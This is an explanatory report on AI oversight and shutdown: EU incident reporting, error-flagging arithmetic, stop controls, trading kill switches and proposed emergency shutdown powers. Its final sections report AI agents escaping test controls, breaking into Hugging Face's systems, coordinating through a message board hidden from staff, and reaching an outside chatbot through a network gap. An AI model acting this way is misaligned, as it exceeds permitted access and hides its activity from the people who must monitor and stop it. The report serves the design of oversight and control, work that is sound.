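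The narrow reading matters most where other laws already require incident reports. For medical devices, and for providers under equivalent reporting rules, the AI Act adds only a duty to report breaches of fundamental rights. If the Commission reads that category narrowly, providers in those sectors will have little to report under the Act.

The duty to report still applies when a human decision comes between the system and the harm. Under the draft, an AI system that misreads a scan indirectly causes harm if a physician relies on it and gives the wrong treatment. The draft excludes unexpected errors by users, but that exclusion should not cover a case handler's careless approval. The Act requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, so a provider can hardly call such an approval unexpected.

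The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on serious incidents by August 2025. The draft came out that September, and the Commission later listed the guidance among its plans for 2026.

Discrimination is harder to report than a death because it is harder to notice. Nobody will know that software treats seasonal workers eleven times worse until someone compares the groups. An agency that never checks has nothing to report and no reason to suspend the system, while one that monitors carefully takes on more legal duties.

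### The OECD's definitions and UNESCO's wider view

The OECD defines an "AI incident" as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm, and an "AI hazard" as one that could lead to such harm. The Commission's draft quotes both definitions. A corrupt payroll feed that the agency notices before any letters go out is a hazard. The AI Act does not require hazards as such to be reported, but a deployer that sees a risk must still inform the authority.

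Under the OECD's definition, any violation of human rights can make an event an incident, and a serious violation makes it a serious incident. The definition also covers breaches of labour and intellectual property rights. A single wrongful refusal of benefits could therefore count as an ordinary incident for the OECD, whereas the Commission's draft would exclude it. The OECD's two-step scale is useful because it includes small events, and twenty ordinary incidents in the same town may be the first sign of a serious one.

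The OECD has an AI Incidents Monitor, which is based on press reports, and a Common Reporting Framework for recording incidents in a consistent form. The Commission says it wants the EU's rules to align with the OECD's work wherever possible. Alignment could make it easier for an authority in Spain to recognise a fault already recorded in Canada. Even with consistent records, a country may have more recorded incidents only because it is better at recording them.

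UNESCO's Recommendation goes beyond incident reports and calls for continuous assessment of AI's human, social, cultural, economic and environmental effects. This would cover harm that occurs without a malfunction. For example, if older people stop applying for benefits because they can't cope with an online form, the software makes no wrong decision and the logs contain no error. Only someone who studies the people who didn't apply will notice. But UNESCO sets no deadline and names no authority to receive the results, so a government can easily agree to the assessment without carrying it out.

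### Missed errors and false alarms

An overseer who watches individual outputs has to decide how suspicious a case must look before flagging it for a closer check. In the earlier example, 200 of the agency's 10,000 decisions are wrong and 9,800 are right. If the overseer flags 70% of the wrong decisions and 10% of the right ones, there will be 140 correct flags and 980 false alarms. Only one flag in eight is correct, and 60 wrong decisions go unflagged.

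The overseer could flag more cases by lowering the threshold for suspicion, or fewer by raising it. The table compares these choices, then compares software of different quality at the original threshold.

| Overseer and system | Wrong decisions | Flags | Correct flags | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: flags 70% of wrong and 10% of right decisions | 200 | 1,120 | 140 (12.5%) | 60 |
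| Lower threshold: flags 90% and 30% | 200 | 3,120 | 180 (6%) | 20 |
| Higher threshold: flags 40% and 2% | 200 | 276 | 80 (29%) | 120 |
| Original threshold, worse software | 1,000 | 1,600 | 700 (44%) | 300 |
| Original threshold, better software | 20 | 1,012 | 14 (1.4%) | 6 |

The lower threshold catches 40 more errors but adds 2,000 flags. If each flag takes ten minutes to check, the agency uses about eight hours of staff time for each additional error it finds. That is probably worth it when someone would otherwise lose months of income, but not when a name is misspelled on a letter. The right threshold depends on how much harm an error does, and the agency's management should decide this rather than leave it to individual case handlers.

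Changing the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. To reduce both, the overseer needs better information, such as the date an employer filed each payroll record. The EDPS recommends that systems provide confidence scores to help operators judge how reliable an output is. These can direct attention to doubtful cases, but they don't help when the system gives a wrong output a high score. That might happen with the applicant with the misfiled payment, because the payroll record looks clear.

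In the last row, better software makes one-tenth as many errors, but the overseer still raises almost as many flags, and about 71 of every 72 are false alarms. After a few weeks of this, many people would stop taking their own suspicions seriously.

### Paying attention when little happens

The example assumes that the overseer works equally well all day, but people do not. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of them after the first half hour. People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In a 2005 study led by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe, people searching images for tools missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

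Laboratory tasks like these are duller than reading benefit files, and a case handler can take breaks and phone people. Still, the agency's handlers would see only one wrong decision in 50 files, or one in 500 with the better software. If their attention slips and they flag 50% of the errors instead of 70%, 100 of the original 200 get through instead of 60. Improving a system can therefore make its overseers worse at catching the remaining errors. The total harm may still fall, as it does in the table, but the agency shouldn't assume that its handlers will catch the same share of errors as before.

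Shorter shifts and a mix of tasks help reviewers stay attentive. An agency can also plant known errors in live work, as airport security does when it projects images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real bags. Reviewers then see errors more often, but someone has to remove the planted cases before any letters go out. Monitoring at the second level relies much less on sustained attention, because an analyst can study a month's figures in one morning. It works better for rare errors with a common cause, but it comes too late for the people whose letters went out that month.

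### The people in the logs

Logs of how a system works also record what the people using it do. A log that shows whether a case handler opened the payroll file also shows how long the handler took and how that compares with colleagues' times. Critics can reasonably call this surveillance. It can also defeat the purpose of monitoring, because a manager who uses the logs to rank staff by speed encourages them to approve files without reading them.

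Under Article 26, employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on those workers. This helps a warehouse worker whose shifts an AI system assigns, but it may not help the case handler, who uses the benefits software but is not its subject. It also gives workers only a right to know. Data protection law offers more protection because it limits the use of personal data for new purposes. An agency could go further by promising staff that it will use the logs to assess the oversight arrangements, with results reported by team, and not to discipline individuals for being slow.

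The people whose claims the system handles face a different problem. Deployers of listed high-risk systems must tell them that they are subject to one. But to find out whether the software discriminates by ethnicity or disability, someone has to know who belongs to which group, and these are among the details that people most want to keep from the authorities. Since July 2026 the AI Act has allowed deployers to use such sensitive data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. The deployer must:

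- show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do
- limit re-use and apply strong security, such as replacing names with codes
- control and document who has access
- keep the data from other parties
- delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends
- record why it needed the data

These safeguards suit a single investigation better than continuing monitoring. An agency that deletes the data after correcting a bias can't check next year whether the bias has returned, unless it collects the data again. It also can't send the records to the software company, which has to rely on summary figures. The European Union also states that the permission creates no duty to look for bias. A cautious data protection officer may well advise against using the permission, and the agency will then know less about how it treats minorities than the law allows.

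For the police, the Act resolves the conflict mostly in favour of secrecy. Providers' monitoring does not cover sensitive operational data from law enforcement. This protects investigations and keeps suspects' details away from software companies, but it makes it harder for a provider to learn if its face-matching system keeps picking out innocent people from one minority. Police forces that search recorded footage for faces must document each use and send annual reports to the market surveillance and data protection authorities. Article 26 does not require these reports to count false matches or break them down by group.

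## How are operating limits and stop controls built into a system?

Designers can limit a system before anyone uses it by setting the conditions in which it may run, the cases it must pass to a person and the actions it cannot take without permission. A stop control handles failures that those limits don't prevent. It must do more than cut the power, because a crane may drop its load when it loses power, and people may stop receiving benefits if the software that pays them is shut down. Designers therefore need to decide what safe state the system should end up in before they design the stop control.

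### Limits that people set in advance

A benefits agency that finds too many wrong refusals among seasonal workers can narrow what its software does instead of switching it off. The low-visibility rule in the table comes from the European Commission's White Paper, and the other entries are illustrations.

| Limit | Driverless car | Benefits software |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions for running | Stops in low visibility | Makes no recommendations if the payroll data is over a week old |
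| Threshold that sends a case to a person | Alerts a remote operator when roadworks block the lane | Passes on any claim with conflicting income records |
| Action that needs permission | Cannot cross a solid line until the operator agrees | Cannot issue a refusal; only a case handler's account can |

Each limit needs a value that a machine can check. For a limit on driving in low visibility, someone has to decide how many metres the car must be able to see. The agency likewise has to decide how large a difference between two income records counts as a conflict. A threshold of €1 may send nearly every file to a case handler, while a threshold of €500 will miss a small misfiled payment.

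The agency can choose sensibly only if it knows where the software works well. The Commission proposed in the White Paper that high-risk systems come with information about their expected accuracy and the conditions in which they should work as intended.

Permission limits are most reliable when they sit outside the software they restrict. If the benefits software has no access to the system that prints letters, it cannot send a refusal, however high its confidence score. A faulty update could remove a limit that exists only as a setting inside the software.

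### Why a system may not notice that it has left its limits

In fog, a car's software may have to estimate visibility from the same cameras that the fog is degrading. It can then have difficulty distinguishing an image of an empty road from a washed-out image that hides a lorry.

In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot crashed fatally after failing to detect a white lorry crossing a highway against a bright sky. The EDPS cites the unusual light and the rarity of such obstacles in the system's training data. A rule requiring the software to hand control to the driver when it detects an obstacle it can't handle would not have helped, because the software didn't detect the lorry.

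Confidence scores have a similar weakness. A model calculates them from patterns in its training data, and it can give a high score to an input unlike anything in that data. Even a correct low score has no effect unless someone has linked it to an action. The EDPS gives the example of Babylon Health's symptom checker, which a service within the UK's National Health Service offered to patients. The healthcare regulator reported in 2018 that the checker had missed serious conditions such as heart attacks. It would have been safer, though cruder, for the checker to send everyone with chest pain to a doctor.

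Simple independent checks avoid some of these problems. A separate visibility sensor, a map of approved roads or a rule that checks the date of the payroll data will work even when the main model is wrong. But such checks catch only the conditions somebody thought of, so a careful designer also uses confidence scores.

### What a handover needs

In a handover, a person takes control while the task is still under way. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television show on a phone. According to the EDPS, American accident investigators found that the distraction kept the driver from acting in time. They also criticised Uber for a design that did too little to ensure the driver was paying attention.

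A reliable handover needs several things:

- a trigger that doesn't depend on the person noticing the problem
- a warning early enough for the person to understand the situation before acting
- someone who is available and has practised the task
- a display that shows what is happening without overloading the person
- a safe default if nobody responds

Practice matters because a person can be present and still unable to take over. Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009 after its automated systems failed. The EDPS says the pilots could not respond effectively, partly because they had relied on systems they didn't understand well enough.

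The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires remote-controlled machinery to stop automatically if it detects no validation signal within a set time. Some autonomous mobile machines, such as driverless vehicles on a building site, must have a remote supervisory function and must not be able to operate when that function is inactive.

The supervisor of such a machine may only stop it, start it or move it to a safe position, and only while able to see it, directly or by camera. Read literally, this means a supervisor who relies on a camera cannot stop the machine if the camera fails. The regulation partly makes up for this by requiring the machine to perform its safety functions by itself.

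For a benefits claim, the safe default is to keep the file open until someone reviews it. Refusing it automatically after 30 days would clear the queue but harm the applicant.

### From noticing a fault to restarting

Article 14 of the AI Act mentions a "stop" button or a similar procedure, but pressing a button is only one of six steps in stopping a system. Suppose the benefits agency's payroll feed becomes corrupted.

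1. Detecting the need: a supervisor sees that refusals have doubled.
2. Deciding: someone with the authority to halt the software does so. If only the director has that authority, the agency needs a deputy for when the director is away.
3. Sending the command: the control has to work while other things are failing. Under the Machinery Regulation, an emergency stop must be available at all times, whatever mode the machine is in.
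4. Halting in a safe state: the software stops making recommendations and unsent refusals wait, while existing payments continue.
5. Confirming the halt: someone checks that no more letters are going out, including any already with a printing contractor. The Machinery Regulation has a similar rule for machines that work together, whose stop controls must also be able to stop related equipment if it would be dangerous to leave it running.
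6. Restarting: someone finds and repairs the fault first. On a machine, releasing the emergency stop must only permit a restart, which normally takes a separate, deliberate act.

The early steps can take much longer than the command. Suppose the agency decides 10,000 claims a year, or 40 each working day, and its software normally refuses ten of those 40. The corrupt feed raises this to 20, so ten people a day are wrongly refused.

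| Step | Time taken | People wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the fault in the weekly figures | 5 days | 50 |
| Deciding, after a second opinion | 2 days | 20 |
| Sending the command through the software company | 1 day | 10 |
| Total | 8 days | 80 |

Adding a stop button to the agency's own screen would spare ten people, while checking the refusal figures daily instead of weekly would spare 40 and probably cost less.

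### Two seconds at 50 km/h

If the overseer of a vehicle moving at 50 km/h takes two seconds to react to a danger, the vehicle travels about 28 metres before the brakes begin to work. Braking on a dry road takes roughly another 14 metres, for a total of about 42 metres.

Suppose a child steps into the road 30 metres ahead. The overseer starts to brake with two metres left, and the car hits the child at about 46 km/h. An automatic brake that reacts in a fifth of a second would stop the car after 17 metres, well short of the child.

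Someone who has been looking at a phone will also probably take longer than two seconds to react. The table shows how far a vehicle travels before it starts to brake.

| Speed | Automatic brake (0.2 seconds) | Attentive overseer (2 seconds) | Distracted overseer (5 seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 2 metres | 17 metres | 42 metres |
| 50 km/h | 3 metres | 28 metres | 69 metres |
| 100 km/h | 6 metres | 56 metres | 139 metres |

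The same arithmetic can turn "low visibility" into a speed limit. If fog hides everything beyond 20 metres, a car with the automatic brake can drive at up to about 55 km/h and stop within the distance it can see. A car that relies on an attentive overseer must stay below about 28 km/h. Both figures assume a dry road, so real limits in fog should be lower. A speed limit set in advance can give a human overseer enough time to act, but few people would want to use a car limited to 28 km/h.

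### Why cutting the power isn't always safe

Engineers distinguish three ways of stopping a machine. The first two descriptions in the table follow Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1*, a manufacturer's guide to the international standard on emergency stops. The third follows the usual engineering definition.

| Stop category | What happens | Possible danger |
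|---|---|---|
| 0 | The moving parts lose power immediately, so the stop is uncontrolled | A heavy saw blade keeps spinning |
| 1 | The machine uses its power to brake, then the power goes off | Braking fails if the fault is in the brake or its controls |
| 2 | The machine stops under control and keeps its power | It could move again if its controls fail |

A category 0 stop is the simplest and depends least on working electronics. It suits a machine that comes to rest quickly and harmlessly by itself. A robot arm holding a heavy part may be safer with a category 2 stop, because it needs power to keep its grip.

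The Machinery Regulation similarly requires a machine to cut the energy to its moving parts after a normal stop or, if it has to keep the energy on for operational reasons, to monitor and maintain the stop. An emergency stop must halt the dangerous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and may have to trigger a protective movement, such as opening two rollers that have trapped a hand. A machine does not need an emergency stop if one would not reduce the risk.

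Lifting equipment must not drop its load even if the power fails. A common solution is a brake that needs electricity to stay open, so it closes by itself in a power cut. The failure itself then puts the machine in its safe state, without anyone having to act.

A driverless car on a motorway is harder to stop safely, because leaving it stationary in a fast lane would be dangerous. It has to keep steering until it reaches the hard shoulder, which requires working sensors and computers. If those have failed, the car needs a second, simpler system that can bring it to the roadside.

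Under the regulation, an emergency stop backs up other safeguards but can't replace them. A manufacturer still has to fit a guard on a saw that has an emergency stop. By the same principle, a software company couldn't excuse a high error rate by saying that the agency can switch the product off.

### Cancelling every order at once

Financial firms have long used software that acts faster than people can follow. In August 2012 a faulty program at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million.

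*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue they use. Firms must also know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order. Without that information, a firm would have to cancel all its orders to stop one faulty algorithm.

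In *Kill functionality* (2017), ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, allows a firm to use a combination of switches and procedures instead of a single switch, as long as one decision can immediately withdraw all of its orders or any subset. Trading venues need their own switch. A rule in the handbook of the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, requires a venue to be able to cancel a member's orders on request when the member is technically unable to do so.

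Most of the regulation covers what firms must do before anyone uses the kill switch. Firms must test new algorithms away from the live market and check that they can switch the algorithms off under stressed conditions. Once a year, they must test their systems and controls at twice the highest volumes of messages and trades from the previous six months, because a control that works when trading is light may fail when thousands of orders are waiting. They must also review and test their plans for shutdowns and other disruptions every year. In its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), ESMA adds that it is good practice to consider retesting after a change to the kill switch's logic.

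The staffing rules require compliance staff to be able to reach someone with access to the kill functionality at all times. The trader in charge and a risk control team that does not report to the trader both watch the trading in real time. Their systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. Risk and compliance staff also need enough authority to challenge traders, who may be reluctant to stop a program that has been making money.

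Firms must also set limits on the price, value and number of orders. ESMA distinguishes hard blocks, which stop an order that exceeds a limit, from soft blocks, which give a warning at a lower threshold that the trader can dismiss. A trader must not be able to override a hard block or get round it by splitting the order into smaller ones. For soft blocks, ESMA recommends making the trader do something active before dismissing the warning, such as entering the order details again, so that dismissing it doesn't become a reflex.

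Detailed rules do not guarantee good controls. After a flash crash in Nordic markets in 2022, ESMA and national authorities reviewed firms' limits on orders. They found that most firms had built in such limits, but set and managed them in different ways that were not always robust.

Even so, a benefits agency could copy much of this. It could start with a contract that lets it suspend a system without the supplier's consent, as ESMA expects of trading firms that outsource their algorithms. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop control, but it doesn't require a yearly test of that control or an alert within a set time. It also doesn't currently classify AI-based trading as high-risk, so some of the EU's most detailed rules on stopping software apply to systems outside the Act's oversight duties. One likely reason for the difference is that a trading firm loses its own money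 when it stops too late, whereas a wrongful refusal of benefits mainly harms the applicant.

### A safe state for people who depend on payments

Cancelling orders doesn't undo trades that have already gone through. A firm that has bought shares by mistake still owns them, so the trading regulation requires alternative arrangements for managing open orders and positions. The firm must also be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorder in the market. Stopping benefits software likewise does nothing for people whose claims it has already refused.

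| What is in progress | A safe state |
|---|---|
| Existing payments | Continue at the last approved amount |
| Refusals not yet sent | Wait until a person has checked them |
| Refusals sent since the fault began | The agency reopens them and tells the applicants |
| New claims | Staff decide them, starting with people who have no other income |

Continuing all payments will mean overpaying some people. The agency should decide beforehand whether it will reclaim the money, since a sudden debt can do as much harm as a missed payment.

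In medical care, too, stopping can be more dangerous than continuing. Some insulin pumps adjust the dose automatically using readings from a glucose sensor. If the sensor fails, these pumps typically return to a preset rate, because stopping insulin could endanger the user within hours. Software that schedules home care visits could similarly return to the last schedule a manager approved, as long as carers can still get a copy when the system is down.

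New claims need a fallback service, another way to do the work while the system is off. If 40 claims arrive each day and a case handler needs 30 minutes to decide each one without software, the work takes 20 hours a day, or about three full-time handlers. An agency that has kept only one handler can decide 14 claims a day, so the queue grows by 26 a day and 260 people are waiting after two working weeks.

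A director who expects such a queue has a strong reason to leave faulty software running. The fallback service is therefore part of the stop control, because without it the agency can't realistically shut the software down. The service is expensive, and a ministry that bought the software to save on staff may not want to pay for handlers it seldom needs. Handlers who normally check recommendations could fill the gap, but they need to practise deciding claims from scratch. Working without the software one day a month would keep up their skills and test whether the fallback works.

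An agency may also lose a system it did not want to stop, for example because an authority orders a shutdown. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, warns that this could disrupt daily work around the world and that organisations need a plan for it. If an agency's fallback runs on the same AI model as its main system, losing that model would stop both.

### Automatic cut-offs and human judgement

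Speed is the clearest argument for letting a machine trigger the stop, as in the example of the child in the road. Employees may also hesitate to halt a profitable system because they could have to explain a mistaken stop to an angry manager. People under pressure can also make things worse. Staff at Knight Capital tried to stop the unwanted orders by removing new code from servers where it was working correctly, which caused more unwanted orders.

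Automatic safety systems can respond wrongly to a situation. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software called MCAS automatically adjusted the stabiliser and sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly. The EDPS says that pilots, who had too little information and training, hesitated or struggled to override it, and two aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019. MCAS did not shut anything down, but a cut-off that acts on bad data can be just as hard to override.

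For most systems, the practical difficulty is false alarms. Suppose the benefits agency automatically halts refusals once the software has refused a set number of the day's 40 claims. The software refuses ten claims on an average day, but chance alone will produce more on some days. The table assumes that claims are independent and that the corrupt payroll feed doubles the average to 20.

| Refusals in a day that trigger a halt | False halts | Chance of catching the fault on its first day |
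|---|---|---|
| 15 | About 14 a year | 96% |
| 20 | About one in seven years | 56% |

If a halt only holds letters back until someone reviews them the next morning, 14 false halts a year do little harm, and the agency should choose 15. If a halt also stops payments, even one false halt is serious. An agency with a good safe state can therefore let a machine trigger the stop much more readily.

Neither threshold would reveal the problem with seasonal workers, who make only about four of the 40 daily claims. A cut-off reacts only to what it measures, so a person would have to hear from three applicants with the same late-filing employer and suspect a pattern.

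The trading regulation combines automatic and human control. When an algorithm has repeated a strategy a set number of times, the system must switch off automatically and stay off until a designated member of staff re-enables it. This allows a fast stop and leaves the restart, for which there is usually more time, to a person. The arrangement suits systems that can stop safely. It would be a poor choice for software that directs ambulances, because an unnecessary halt could cause deaths. The automatic response there should probably be a switch to human dispatchers. The person who restarts a system also needs protection from the pressure of a growing queue, for example through a rule that the software must first pass a test on the files it got wrong.

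## Who can order a system restricted or shut down?

In the EU, lawmakers, courts, companies, national authorities and the European Commission can restrict or stop some AI systems. Most of them need evidence of a breach or a risk, and their procedures often take days or weeks. After AI agents escaped from test environments in 2026, politicians in California and Congress proposed powers to shut down the most advanced models more quickly in an emergency. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

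### Nine banned practices

A ban is the broadest restriction, because it applies to everyone and doesn't depend on an official weighing up each system. The European Commission's *AI Act* page counts nine practices that the Act prohibits:

1. harmful manipulation and deception
2. harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, such as age or disability
3. social scoring
4. assessing or predicting the risk that an individual will commit a crime
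5. untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage to build facial recognition databases
6. emotion recognition in workplaces and schools
7. sorting people by biometric data to deduce certain protected characteristics, such as religion
8. live remote biometric identification by the police in public places
9. generating child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of people without their consent

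The first eight bans took effect in February 2025. The 2026 amendment added the ninth, which applies from December 2026.

Several of the bans are narrow. The ban on crime prediction covers only predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits, and employers may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons. A benefits agency would break the ban on social scoring if it cut people's payments because of unrelated behaviour, such as unpaid library fines. But software that wrongly refuses people because it misreads payroll data is not banned, so the applicant with the misfiled payment has to rely on other powers.

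Bans also take a long time to introduce. The 2026 amendment took eight months to pass, which is fast for the EU, and the new ban took effect more than four months later. Fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, give large companies a strong reason to comply, but an authority still has to discover the banned practice before it can impose one.

### Asking a judge before using live facial recognition

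The eighth ban, on police use of live facial recognition in public, has exceptions. Police may use it only if national law allows it, and only to find specific victims or missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in certain serious crimes. A court or an independent administrative authority must authorise each use in advance, and must have objective evidence or clear indications that the use is necessary and proportionate.

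In an urgent case the police can start before getting authorisation, but they must request it within 24 hours. If the court refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results. This is a sensible compromise for a kidnapping, although deleting the results doesn't undo an arrest already made.

### Withdrawing an unsafe product

Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system has the first duty to act. If it has reason to consider that the system breaks the Act, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. Withdrawing the benefits software stops further sales, but an agency that already has it can keep using it unless the provider also disables or recalls it. A provider that wants to look responsible at little cost may prefer withdrawal, even though this doesn't protect people whose claims the software is already handling.

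The provider has a conflict of interest, because a recall costs money and invites lawsuits. The national market surveillance authority can therefore overrule it. If the authority has sufficient reason to think a system presents a risk, it evaluates the system. If it finds a breach, it orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system by a deadline of at most 15 working days. If the company fails to act, the authority can prohibit or restrict the system. It can also demand action on a system that meets every requirement but is still dangerous.

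The authority must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before it issues an order. In an urgent case, it can issue the order first and hear the company afterwards. The company can challenge the order in a national court. Other member states and the Commission have three months to object to a national ban, or 30 days if the ban concerns a prohibited practice. If nobody objects, authorities elsewhere in the EU must restrict the system as well.

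The AI Act gives weaker powers to equality bodies and other public bodies that protect fundamental rights. They can request documents about a high-risk system and, if those aren't enough, ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test. The Act does not let them order the system shut down, though they keep any powers they have under other laws. This limit is a weakness, because an equality body is more likely than a product-safety inspector to recognise discrimination against seasonal workers who mostly belong to one ethnic minority.

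The benefit applicant can complain to the market surveillance authority but can't make it act. The agency using the software can suspend its use sooner than anyone else, because the Act requires the agency to do so when it has reason to consider the software a risk.

The Commission supervises general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots and many other products. Since August 2026 it has been able to ask a provider to reduce a serious EU-wide risk or, where necessary, to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that refuses can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

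| Who acts in the EU | Trigger | Speed | Safeguard or appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | A practice it considers unacceptable | Months or years | Court of Justice |
| Court or independent authority | A police request to use live facial recognition | Before use; in emergencies, police must ask within 24 hours | Refusal ends the use; data deleted |
| Provider | Reason to consider that its system breaks the Act | Immediately | The authority can check |
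| Market surveillance authority | A risk and, usually, a breach | Company gets up to 15 working days | Hearing, before or after; national courts |
| Commission | A breach or serious risk from a general-purpose model | No fixed deadline | Talks with the provider; EU courts |

Authorities will make little use of most of these powers over high-risk systems before December 2027, when the first rules for such systems begin to apply. So far they have relied mainly on older laws, especially data protection law.

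### What happened to ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Rite Aid

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It acted under the GDPR's power to limit processing temporarily. ChatGPT can't answer people without processing what they type, so OpenAI blocked it in Italy, although the Garante hadn't mentioned switching off an AI system in its order.

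The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and seemed to have no legal basis for training its models on that data. It also criticised the lack of an age check and the false information ChatGPT gave about real people. In April it listed the changes that would end the suspension. OpenAI published clearer information, let people object to the use of their data for training and asked users to confirm their age. It said it could delete false statements about people but could not yet correct them. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, although one of the original complaints was only partly resolved.

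The investigation continued, and in December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. The company challenged the fine in court. The emergency order took effect in about a day, but a decision on the merits took about 20 months. If a service had to stay off that whole time, the order could ruin a small company before anyone established that it had done nothing wrong.

On 28 January 2025, the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked the Chinese company DeepSeek for information about its chatbot and gave it 20 days to answer. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante found this reply completely insufficient and on 30 January ordered an immediate limit on the processing of Italian users' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores.

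The order could not restrict the model itself, because DeepSeek had published the weights of R1, the numbers that determine how it works, earlier that month. Anyone who had downloaded them could run a copy. This may not matter much for privacy, since someone who runs the model at home sends no data to DeepSeek, but it would matter a great deal if the danger came from the model's capabilities.

The US order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid restricted how the company could use facial recognition, not the product itself. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, announced a settlement that barred Rite Aid from using the technology for surveillance for five years. The settlement also required the company to delete the images it had collected and any models built from them. Rite Aid's system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and staff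 had followed, searched or accused some of them. The company had already stopped using the system in 2020, so the ban could only prevent a relaunch. Rite Aid closed its last stores in 2025, before the five years were over.

### Proposals for an emergency switch

In 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, the best-known early proposal for requiring a shutdown capability, but it did not become law. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used a very large amount of computing power. Before training one, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" of the training and of every copy under its control. The developer would have set the conditions for a shutdown in its own safety plan, taking account of the harm that a sudden stop might do to critical infrastructure. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer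 that broke the law.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, whatever they were used for, and could create a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

Newsom had changed his position by 18 September 2026. In an executive order that day, he told state agencies to advance plans for a kill switch that could shut down advanced models in an emergency, according to China Daily's *California governor calls for 'kill switch' for AI models* (2026). The order cited apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI, and incidents in which AI agents tried to get round security controls or hack other companies. Newsroom America's *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) lists the four advisers: Jason Goldman,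 a former White House chief digital officer, and the academics Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

California announced its recommendations two months later, on 18 November. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) reports that they would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI systems to design their own successors without human input. The plan would add independent testing throughout training and use, and wider reporting of incidents. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) describes the targets as systems that state officials "deem dangerous". The state needs legislation to give officials this power, and its scope will depend largely on how a bill defines danger.

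Members of Congress disagree about who should control the shutdown of AI systems. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. The secretary of homeland security could order them to do so, according to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026). Republican senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave control with the companies. Senator Rand Paul blocked that bill in September, and McEachran reports that Republican Tom Kean Jr introduced a bill of the same name in the House on 24 September. A third bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have the national standards institute write guidelines for controlling AI agents.

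| Proposal | What would stop | Who would order it | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Training and all copies the developer controls | The developer | Conditions in its own safety plan |
| California's recommendations (November 2026) | Systems that officials consider dangerous | State officials | An emergency |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The most powerful systems | Secretary of homeland security | A risk of catastrophic damage |
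| AI Emergency Button Act | Advanced systems | The companies | The company's own judgment |

The last column is the least developed. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that it remains dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what would be switched off and when it would be justified. Public worry helps explain why politicians are moving ahead anyway. In a September poll that Frazier cites, six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development paused. Hale (2026), however, reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the UK government rejected calls for a kill switch that month.

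### OpenAI's pauses and its 35-second halt

While governments debate, companies hold most of the power to shut AI systems down. OpenAI has published the most detailed account of using that power, after an incident in July 2026. During an internal cybersecurity test, its agents escaped the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to Fortune (2026), the agents had cooperated for months beforehand by leaving notes for one another on a message board that OpenAI's staff did not know about. An official with the power to shut the agents down would not have known during those months that there was a reason to do so.

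In response, OpenAI halted research runs whose models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restarted them as it judged each one safe. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. Under a new OpenAI rule for the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is the right default, because a needless pause in research usually does less harm than an escape.

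On 20 September, soon after the rule was introduced, an agent in training found a gap in the network controls and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. Stan gives the timeline from OpenAI's incident report. The monitoring system raised an alert about 12 minutes after the agent's first question got through, and an employee responded within another three minutes. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff had to end it manually about two and a half hours after the alert. If this was one of the most serious alerts, the stop took five times as long as the rule allowed.

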